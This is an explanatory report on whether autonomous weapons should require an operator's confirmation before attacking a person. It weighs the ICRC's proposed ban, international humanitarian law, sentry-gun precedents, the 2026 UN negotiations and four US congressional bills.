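# Requiring human confirmation before autonomous weapons engage individual people

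## What human confirmation means and what the law already requires

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. Whether they should also attack people is more bitterly disputed. Under one proposal, the weapon could attack objects such as missiles, vehicles or radars by itself, but it could attack a person only after human confirmation. Human confirmation means a positive act by an operator, directed at a particular person or group, without which the weapon cannot attack them.

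Not everyone accepts that compromise. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and gives its legal reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The standard in United States policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Some military thinkers reject any fixed rule because they think it would handicap the side that follows it. An army could give its drone operators one of four rules, and a single case is enough to show how they differ.

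### One drone under four rules

A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target and explodes. A platoon launches one over a few square kilometres of farmland. Its software compares the camera picture with a target profile, the general pattern of sensor data that an autonomous weapon treats as a target. This profile describes a human figure with a rifle. After twenty minutes, the software matches it to someone walking along a track with a long gun over one shoulder.

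If the army bans autonomous attacks on people, the platoon was wrong to launch the drone in that mode with that profile, though the person on the track may still be a lawful target. The ban does not cover an attack in which a soldier watches the video, picks out the person and flies the drone in, because the soldier has selected the target. The soldier can also break off that attack for as long as the radio link holds.

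Under a rule that a person must approve each attack, software may still search for targets. When it finds someone, it shows the image to an operator and waits. The drone cannot dive until the operator selects that person as the target, and the selection applies to nobody else. To prevent the attack at this stage, the operator only has to withhold approval. After approval, stopping the attack requires an abort, a command that stops or diverts the weapon before it strikes, and a drone may lack that function or lose the signal.

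Supervision with a veto can look almost the same on the screen, but the software selects the person. The operator sees the selection, perhaps with a few seconds' countdown, and can stop the attack, but the drone dives if the operator does nothing.

Full delegation removes the operator. The software selects the person on the track, the drone engages, and nobody can call it back. Someone did decide to launch the drone, but they did so twenty minutes earlier, on the basis of an area and a target profile. For the ICRC, the legal difficulty is that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person will trigger a strike, or when and where.

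In this report, to select is to settle on a particular person or thing to attack, and to engage is to apply force to it. Detection comes before both, so software that marks forty people in a field has not selected any of them until an operator or a further step in the program settles on one. Pursuit comes after selection. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked roughly this way. An operator selected the target, and the guidance system could keep pursuing it when the data link failed, as Just Security describes.

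A weapon that needs human confirmation does not strike if its operator does nothing, whereas one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. The operator might fail to respond because they have fainted or because enemy jamming has cut the link.

The usual shorthand treats targeting as a loop of decisions. A human "in the loop" has to confirm an attack, a human "on the loop" can veto it, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. Just Security matches the first two to Pentagon terms. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operator can stop an attack but need not approve it.

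The word "roughly" matters because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and nobody can say with confidence whether the original selection still covers each tank the swarm attacks. The same problem would arise on the track if an operator approved an attack on "that patrol" and half the patrol then ran into a village. The operator would have confirmed a group, and it is unclear how far that approval would still apply.

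Users can supervise a weapon more closely than its technology requires. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage.

A definition based on what a weapon can do therefore covers different weapons from one based on how it is used. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. The description, which the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post for the blog EJIL: Talk!, covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention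 by a human operating the system. Sari points out that basing the description on capability widens its scope considerably. Read literally, it might include a drone like the Altius even when an operator approves every strike.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A drone that waits for approval falls outside this definition, so the ICRC's proposed ban and a confirmation rule would allow many of the same strikes. They differ on design, because the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target people. Its ban might well cover a drone whose approval step a soldier can switch off in a menu, even while that step is on.

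### People and objects

An engagement is anti-personnel if its intended target is a person, and anti-materiel if its intended target is an object, such as a missile, vehicle or radar, even if people are inside it. The number of people killed doesn't affect the category. If human confirmation were required only for anti-personnel engagements, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank and kill the three people inside without anyone's approval, but it would need approval to attack a lone rifleman.

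The ICRC's argument for drawing a line between people and objects is based on how long a legal judgement stays true, though the line looks perverse if the aim is to save lives. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance that every strike it may make will be lawful. A tank is a military objective by nature and will almost certainly still be one when the weapon finds it, but a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. There are precedents for the line in existing treaties. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines. Treaty law also forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for use against equipment.

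The tank crew is the simplest of the hard cases. An attack on the tank is anti-materiel, though the crew may die, because the army would want to destroy the tank even if it were empty. If the crew escapes on foot and a second drone pursues them, its intended targets are people, and a confirmation rule would require an operator to approve the attack. The crew may still be lawful targets. Airmen who parachute from an aircraft in distress have special protection during their descent, but no equivalent rule covers people who bail out of a tank.

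A soldier on a motorcycle is harder to classify. A programmer could write a target profile for motorcycles moving fast towards the front, so that the drone formally attacks an object and needs no approval. The attack is still aimed at the rider, because hardly anyone would use a munition on the motorcycle alone. A useful test is whether the army would still want to strike if the vehicle were empty. The answer is usually yes for a tank and usually no for a motorcycle, so this attack is anti-personnel and an operator should have to confirm it.

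Some states would not apply that test honestly, and a confirmation rule that relied on the profile's label would let whoever writes the profile decide whether the rule applies. The ICRC's proposals would avoid this problem by limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which excludes the motorcycle even if no one admits that the rider is the target. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have repurposed, and civilians flee in trucks of much the same shape.

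The last case is a gun that fires at incoming drones over a position full of troops. Its intended target is an object, so it needs no confirmation, and an operator would seldom have time to give any. Warships and armoured vehicles already carry such defensive systems, usually with a human supervisor who can cancel or suspend the attack. Stray rounds may hit people nearby, but they are not the intended target. However, someone could load a profile for human figures into the same gun, which would make its next attack anti-personnel. The software could also mistake a soldier for a drone. A confirmation rule would not protect that soldier, because it depends on the user's intended target. Only limits on where, when and for how long the gun operates would help, and the ICRC wants those as well.

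### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war, regulates every attack that people carry out with autonomous weapons. The ICRC acknowledges that the law does not explicitly refer to these weapons, apart from the special case of mines. The main text is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC also treats the rules that follow as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too.

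Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. This covers people who are in the power of the enemy, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They are protected only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier who merely runs away has not surrendered and remains a lawful target.

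The ban on attacking people who are hors de combat covers those whom the attacker recognises as such and those whom the attacker should recognise in the circumstances. The second part means an attacker cannot ignore obvious signs that someone is hors de combat. It does not settle whether an army that sends a drone without an operator must have someone watching, and much of the argument over full delegation is about that question.

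The treaty also does not list the gestures that count as a clear expression of surrender. Laying down a weapon and raising both hands is the standard example, but there is no single legally agreed method. States disagree even about the white flag. According to research cited by the ICRC, some states, including Belgium, Cameroon and France, read it as surrender, while others, including Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, read it as a wish to negotiate. Attackers therefore have to rely on context to recognize surrender. The ICRC worries that software may receive similar sensor data from a soldier putting a rifle down and a soldier about to shoulder one. Whether an operator watching the same scene on a screen could tell them apart more reliably is an empirical question.

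A person carrying a gun may be a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. A target profile that consists of a human shape and a rifle contains no information about that aim.

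Article 57, on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. After the planning stage, Article 57(2)(b) still requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

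Most of Article 57 concerns civilians, but the ICRC describes the duty to cancel as applying to any attack that would breach the principle of distinction. That includes attacks on combatants who are hors de combat, such as a surrendering soldier. On that reading, an operator who sees the person on the track drop the rifle and raise both hands must call off the drone if that is feasible.

This duty is much closer to a veto than to confirmation. It requires people to stop an attack once a problem becomes apparent, but it does not require anyone's consent beforehand. Under full delegation the duty has little effect, because nobody is watching who could notice a problem. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons need to let the user monitor the situation and intervene in time or, failing that, have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation.

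No treaty rule expressly requires an operator to approve each strike, and the ICRC identifies none in its October 2025 paper. The ICRC does insist that people make the legal assessments, but it expects them to do so when they activate the weapon. It treats each strike on a selected target as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ on when an attack starts. For the weapons it would still permit, it calls for effective supervision and the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", neither of which requires a person to approve each strike.

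Two arguments in the paper come closer to a legal requirement for human confirmation. The first is that if a commander could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using a weapon that allows human intervention before the strike, the rules on precautions may require that choice. This could amount to a duty to keep an operator in the loop in a village, though it would do much less to protect a soldier alone in open country. The second relies on the old ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. Weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness might breach it, especially in swarms, where many of the people they strike would already be out of the fight. The ICRC adds that whether they do depends on the circumstances and on how the weapons are used.

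The 1997 treaty banning landmines is the closest thing to a confirmation rule in existing treaty law. It outlaws mines that explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not mines that a soldier detonates by command. The ICRC regards victim-activated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. For that one class of weapon, the treaty's parties have already accepted that a human operator must set off the explosion. The United States and Russia never joined the treaty.

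A general rule would need a new agreement, which states have not yet agreed to negotiate. The November 2026 conference that reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate for treaty talks, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. Until they settle it, an army that wants its operators to approve every strike on a person has to write that requirement into its own orders.

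## The view that no autonomous weapon should target people

The ICRC began urging states to limit autonomous weapons in 2015, but left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it called for legal limits in a position paper that makes three recommendations (ICRC, 2021).

The rules proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". They would also prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, but states would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. States would also require effective human supervision, so that someone can intervene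 or deactivate the weapon in time.

The October 2025 paper, which the ICRC reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial updates, keeps this structure and tightens it. In 2021 the ICRC gave "objects that are military objectives by nature" only as an example of how states might limit targets, but in 2025 it made that limit a separate recommendation. Keeping the weapons away from civilians also changed from an example to a specified limit, introduced with "such as" in 2021 and "namely" in the 2026 summary. The ban on targeting people changed from prohibiting force "against persons" to prohibiting the targeting of humans "directly", which makes it clearer that an attack on a crewed tank falls under the restrictions, not the ban.

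The ICRC's reasons for the ban have changed more than the rules it proposes. In 2021 it based the ban primarily on ethics and secondarily on the law of war. In the later paper it repeats that the ethical concerns are serious, but it sets them and the question of accountability aside and argues only from the law. Governments that are unmoved by appeals to dignity still have to answer that legal argument.

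### When approval takes a weapon outside the ban

An army that accepted the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still kill riflemen with drones if an operator approved each attack. In 2021 the ICRC distinguished autonomous weapons from others solely by whether a person chooses the specific target. One of its examples suggests that a person may not have to do much to meet this test. Remote-controlled sentry guns at certain borders and military bases already use software to pick out human targets. As far as the ICRC knew, users still had to authorise the firing, so it did not count these guns as autonomous, although it noted that developers had offered versions that were. Moving from one version to the other might take only a software upgrade, or even a change of doctrine.

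Suppose the guard at the console approves every alert within a second, without looking up from a phone. Under the literal wording of the ICRC's definition, the gun is not autonomous, because a person has intervened. If the test is who chose the target, the gun probably is autonomous, because the software made the choice and the guard went along with it. The definition sets no minimum for what the guard must see or how long the guard must think.

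The ICRC's ethical reasoning is stricter than the ban. In 2021 it wrote that preserving human agency "requires effective human deliberation", and without that nobody has made a morally responsible decision. The guard's reflex does not meet this standard. A weapon with a nominal approval step could therefore escape the ban and still face the main moral objection behind it. This is a practical worry because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

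Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2021), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, would close the gap with a broader rule. They proposed banning both autonomous weapons that target people and any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without "meaningful human control". The second ban would cover the guard if states could agree on what "meaningful" means. Bills that require approval of each strike have the same problem of definition.

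### Whether a target profile can capture protected status

The legal argument for the ban uses the same reasoning as the ICRC's distinction between people and objects. Users must judge every possible strike in advance, but a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC adds that no target profile can list every way people surrender, collapse from wounds or stop taking part in the fighting. So neither the user at activation nor the weapon at the time of the strike can judge whether it is lawful.

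The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. Someone could accept this and still think the risk tolerable.

Opponents of the demand for advance judgment can object that the law does not require certainty from anyone else. A commander who orders an artillery barrage knows that a shell may hit a soldier who surrendered after it was fired. The ICRC itself asks users to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes. But surrender and injury are among the most foreseeable events in a battle, and they become more likely the longer a weapon is active. A shell is in the air for about a minute, whereas a loitering munition may search for targets for half an hour.

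Even a fenced strip with no civilians in it can contain people who should not be attacked. North Korean soldiers have defected on foot across the Korean Demilitarized Zone, and an intruder lying wounded on the wire is hors de combat like any other casualty.

The claim about target profiles is the most open to challenge. It holds for a simple profile, such as a human outline and a rifle, which is predictable but cannot recognize surrender. A model trained on a great deal of video does not need a list of gestures and might recognize surrender from context. But if nobody can say what in the picture will trigger the model, the ICRC regards using it as tantamount to blind firing, so it may fall under the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons.

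This dilemma may be too simple. An army could test a model against thousands of staged surrenders and know its error rate well without being able to explain any single error. Commanders send nineteen-year-old soldiers into combat with roughly the same kind of knowledge about them. The word "sufficiently" in the ICRC's formula leaves room for that answer, though staged surrenders in good light would be weak evidence of how the model would handle real ones in smoke. The legal argument rests partly on a prediction about technology, so a state that accepts it today could drop it when the test results improve.

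### Dignity and restraint

The argument from dignity does not depend on how well the software works. According to Human Rights Watch, even weapons that adequately protected human life could not respect human dignity, because they could not fully appreciate the value of a life or what its loss means. On this view, whoever decides to kill someone can still treat the victim as a person only if they understand what they are taking away. Software cannot understand this, so if it decides who dies, nobody has treated the victim as a person, even if the victim was a lawful target.

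Older weapons seem to have the same problem, however. A gunner who shells a trench from fifteen kilometres away does not weigh the life of any particular soldier in it, and a soldier killed this way gains nothing from the fact that a human made the decision. Supporters of the ban can answer that the gunner at least decides to kill the people in that trench at that hour, while the user of an autonomous weapon decides only that anyone who matches a description may be killed somewhere in an area. But this is a difference of degree, and it almost disappears when gunners shell a crossroads to keep the enemy away from it.

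A more persuasive version of the argument concerns restraint. The ICRC observes that people may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful, and that removing human agency removes this possibility. An operator who sees an enemy soldier washing in a stream may let the soldier live, while an autonomous weapon will strike if the soldier fits its target profile. This version does not depend on whether killing someone with a shell is more respectful than killing them with a drone. It also gives human confirmation a purpose beyond legal checking, because the operator has a chance to show mercy. Confirmation serves that purpose only if the operator considers the decision rather than pressing a key by reflex.

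Neither version fits neatly with a line between people and objects. When an autonomous weapon destroys a crewed tank, the crew also die because a sensor matched a profile, without anyone having looked at them. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that people who object to algorithms deciding who lives or dies do not always make clear whether they want to rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It called the concern "most acute" for the last group, but it was comparing them with weapons aimed at unmanned objects such as missiles, so the comparison does not settle the case of a crewed tank. Someone concerned mainly with dignity has reason to support broader restrictions than the ICRC does.

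### Who answers for a wrongful death

The best-known version of the argument from responsibility is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots*. Sparrow argues that in a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths. If an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, the programmers may have warned the army about its limits, the commander did not choose the victims, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can fairly be held responsible, the army should not have used the weapon. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, makes a legal version of this argument to diplomats. It says these weapons may kill more people than intended, or different people, so judges may have difficulty assigning responsibility for war crimes.

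The ICRC's position supports a good objection to the claim that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments and remain accountable for them. If they do, the commander who sent the drone is accountable for what it did, so there is no gap.

A commander may be held responsible for launching a drone recklessly, but that is a different charge from killing a soldier who had surrendered. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and the commander did not know that this soldier existed. States could narrow this gap in accountability by making reckless activation a crime in itself. The accountability argument therefore supports stricter liability at least as well as it supports a ban.

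Human confirmation would help by identifying who approved each killing. It could also do harm if approval is only nominal, because the operator may take the blame for a choice the software made while the people who designed the process may escape it.

### Whether a careful machine would kill fewer people wrongly

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and they fire too early because hesitating might get them killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire until it has better evidence, even if the enemy destroys it while it waits. Arkin claims only that such a machine might do better than people under the same stress, not that it would be perfect. He has preferred a moratorium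 to a permanent ban. If he is right, some innocent people would die because of such a ban.

The ICRC replied in 2021, without naming Arkin, that this is the wrong comparison because humans still fight the wars, whichever weapons they use. It argued for comparing people's performance when they choose the targets with their performance when weapons strike targets they have not specifically chosen. In its view, using the second kind of weapon makes every existing difficulty worse.

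The reframing is fair, but it leaves open the empirical question of which arrangement leads to fewer wrongful deaths. The ICRC gave no figures, and Arkin's case was a forecast about machines that did not yet exist.

A stronger reply to Arkin is that most of what he hopes for does not require autonomy. An army could use the same software to block an attack on someone who appears to be surrendering, and still require an operator to approve any attack that the software lets through. The operator and the software would then each catch some of the other's mistakes. The ICRC makes the related point that limits on autonomous weapons do not prevent armies from using new technology to aim more precisely.

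This combination fails where jamming cuts the radio link, which is where armies most want autonomy. There, the alternative to an autonomous drone whose targets nobody can confirm may be no drone strike at all. It may also be a barrage of unguided shells, and that comparison is less favorable to the ban. Human Rights Watch would still hold its position, because its argument from dignity does not depend on the number of deaths, but that argument gives people who care mainly about reducing deaths no reason to agree.

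### The landmine precedent

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. States first restricted mines and required precautions, then banned them completely when those measures had not dealt with the harm. The ICRC argues from this and earlier bans that some of the most effective ones came before armies had widely adopted the weapon, citing the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers.

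A mine can lie in the ground for decades after a war and go off under a child as readily as under a soldier, whereas a drone has a camera and a battery that runs out within the hour. Much of the horror of mines came from their persistence, which a time limit would prevent in drones. But the 1997 treaty also bans mines that deactivate themselves, so its parties objected to more than persistence. Drones can also search for people, which mines cannot do.

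The precedent set by the treaty banning anti-personnel mines has weakened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Their withdrawals suggest that countries may abandon a ban that their main adversary has not accepted, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have the same weakness.

The argument about timing is also getting weaker. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross" in a joint appeal published by the ICRC. In August 2026 they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an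 urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Supporters, opponents and the decision of 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric asked in that second appeal for a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

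Human Rights Watch (2021) gives the clearest list of states that support this view, though it is now some years old. It names ten that argued for a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons within a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted a somewhat different prohibition, on weapons that made life-and-death decisions or lacked human control, among other faults. That prohibition could also cover weapons that don't target people.

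The larger counts of supporting states measure support for a treaty or for talks, and a state can support either without accepting that its own drones may never select a person. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states backed such an instrument by the middle of the November 2026 review conference. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

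Russia and the United States have opposed the idea indirectly, by resisting binding rules in general. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country led the expert group's talks, said that 128 countries had agreed to the group's September 2026 report (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Løvold calls the report heavily watered-down and blames the two countries.

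The review conference took up the matter in November. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal of that kind. According to Løvold, the majority then made one concession after another in closed sessions. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still provided for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the mention of prohibitions too, and by 3:30 both that and the word "negotiate" had been removed.

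The expert group will therefore go on drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the result should be binding, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The outcome does not exclude a ban on targeting people, but the mandate does not mention prohibitions of any kind, and any single state can keep one out. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. On 3 December its law and policy blog published a post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on "the urgent need to revisit a specific prohibition" of anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The word "revisit" suggests that the idea was no longer part of the main negotiations.

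Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s after the Convention's review conference failed to agree on one, and they had a treaty within about a year and a half. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined, so Russia and the United States could stay out and go on developing weapons that select people.

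## The view that a person must approve each strike on a person

The idea that an operator should approve attacks on people, but not on objects, goes back at least to the US Navy engineer John Canning, who proposed it because he wanted fewer operators. In September 2003 the Naval Surface Warfare Center, where he worked, held a meeting in Dahlgren, Virginia, about arming unmanned vehicles. Canning (2009) recalls in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that the hosts were interested in machines that could "decide for themselves when to pull the trigger" and invited Navy and Pentagon lawyers to discuss the legal issues.

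### Machines target machines, people target people

*A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (Canning, 2006) proposed that robots should find and destroy enemy weapons by themselves, but that an operator should take control remotely if the army needed to attack a person, for example to disable the enemy's command. A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch the robot between the two modes. At the time, an operator had to control the release of each robot's weapons so that the robot did not kill someone by accident. Canning complained that this left an operator "welded" to every robot and made large numbers of them too expensive to use.

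Canning did not think the law required this distinction. He quoted a US Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations an army could target either the person holding a gun or the gun itself, and "legally there's no difference". Canning narrowed the targets partly because he expected this to overcome some of the political objections to armed robots. The United States had also already fielded weapons of this kind. The Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them while ignoring surface ships. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system could shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In Canning's phrase, such weapons attack "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", although the archer may die as well.

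He also cited landmines. He attributed the controversy over anti-personnel mines to their staying lethal for decades, but anti-tank mines also stay lethal for decades and caused less controversy. The two types differ in who sets them off, and that difference supports his distinction better than his own explanation does.

A difficulty with Canning's version is that a rifle is a weapon, so one of his robots could attack it without an operator, and the person holding it might well die. Canning accepted this. The robot would first warn the enemy that it was targeting the weapon, and perhaps use a non-lethal device to drive the person away from it. In his view, anyone who kept using the weapon after that would die by their own choice. In the earlier farm track example, the drone could dive at the long gun without anyone's approval and kill the person carrying it.

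The test of whether an army would still strike an empty vehicle does not protect a person holding a rifle, because Canning wanted his robots to destroy abandoned rifles too. A rule meant to protect people therefore has to treat an attack on something a person is holding as an attack on that person.

### What the makers of sentry guns said

In 2010 South Korea deployed two robotic sentries armed with automatic weapons and 40-millimetre grenade launchers along the Korean Demilitarized Zone, Popular Science (2010) reported. When a robot's sensors detected a threat, the robot alerted a command centre, where an operator used its cameras and microphones to try to identify whoever was approaching.

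The best-known of these guns is Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1. It can spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile at night, and its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres, according to Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015). Its software treats any person in the zone as an enemy. The gun can give a spoken warning and recognise a surrender if the intruder drops a weapon and raises both hands. It also identifies people by voice recognition and an access code, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*.

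Samsung insisted that a person approves every shot. In 2007 the company told Popular Science that someone must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could not automatically fire at what they detected. But Myung Ho Yoo, who led the team that built the gun, had said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, and Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. That is weak evidence, because an engineer might say the same of a gun that always waits for a person. Velez-Green also cites stronger evidence: a report for the US Office of Naval Research and the roboticist Ronald Arkin both described an autonomous mode. Still, he concludes that outsiders cannot be sure the gun had one. He adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode after the bad press about killer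 robots.

Unlike an operator's approval, a spoken warning informs the person in front of the gun and gives them a chance to change the outcome. But a warning helps only people who can hear it, understand it and respond, which an intruder lying unconscious on the wire cannot do.

DODAAM, another South Korean company, showed its Super aEgis II turret at a robot exhibition in 2010. According to New Atlas, the turret could detect and lock onto people from kilometres away, by day or night and in any weather. At that distance, an operator relies almost entirely on the picture from the gun's own sensors and will probably miss anything they miss. The operator's approval is therefore a less independent check than it seems.

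### The case for the rule

People who favour the rule today talk more about responsibility than about the cost of operators. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that no machine should have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The office of Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, makes a more military version of the argument in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). An army sets the rank needed to order lethal force, and that determines who is accountable for the order. Software that makes the decision has no rank and cannot be court-martialled.

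Sparrow argues in *Killer robots* that someone must be able to be justly held responsible for deaths in war. Confirmation also offers a way to meet this condition without giving up the drones. The operator chose to strike that person at that moment, based on the evidence on the screen, and so cannot plead ignorance as a commander who launched an autonomous drone could. This is the rule's clearest advantage over full delegation, though it is weaker if the operator had only two seconds and a blurred image.

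Supporters also argue that the rule does little harm where speed matters most, because it doesn't apply to missile defence. One of Canning's slides shows how little time a Patriot crew has. The radar may lock onto a missile 50 miles away, and at five times the speed of sound the missile covers about a mile every second, so the crew has less than a minute to respond. A soldier on foot needs several minutes to cross the 800 metres in front of an SGR-A1, even at a run. A rule that applies only to people therefore mostly adds delay where operators have time to decide. The argument is weaker for snipers, who can attack without coming closer. Velez-Green points out that the split second an operator needs might let the sniper get away and shoot again.

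The remaining argument is that armies will accept this rule more readily than a ban, because they could keep their drones, their targeting software and the right to kill the same enemy soldiers. Semi-autonomous weapons also already work in roughly this way. There is some evidence for this argument in Congress, where Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, co-sponsored a bill on the subject with Beyer. But the loosest wording gained the most support there. The Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

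The argument rests mostly on hope when applied to other countries. A confirmation rule prohibits unapproved strikes, and in November 2026 Russia reportedly objected to any mention of prohibitions. A government that rejects the word seems unlikely to accept even a mild prohibition.

### Four bills in Congress

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the Senate on 17 March. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. In July Beyer, Barrett and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House. Only Gillibrand's bill comes close to requiring approval of each target.

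| Bill | Must a person approve each target? | Who is responsible? | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | No. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Nobody in particular | The defense secretary can waive the rule for a year at a time |
| Gillibrand, June | Nearly. An operator must select the person, or a specific group | A decision-maker or chain of decision-makers for each type of use | Congress can authorise a named weapon |
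| Schiff, June | No | A designated commander, for each engagement or class of engagements | One commander can cover a whole class |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, July | No. Oversight is enough, but for five years someone must verify targets | A commander or operator, for each use of force | Missile defence and similar systems are exempt |

Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions, none of which allows an autonomous weapon to attack people. A weapon that attacks people would have to be semi-autonomous. Its software could find people, suggest them as targets and guide the weapon to them, but an operator would have to select the targets.

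The bill also covers weapons whose approval step a soldier can switch off in a menu. A semi-autonomous weapon qualifies only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous one, so Canning's dial would be illegal.

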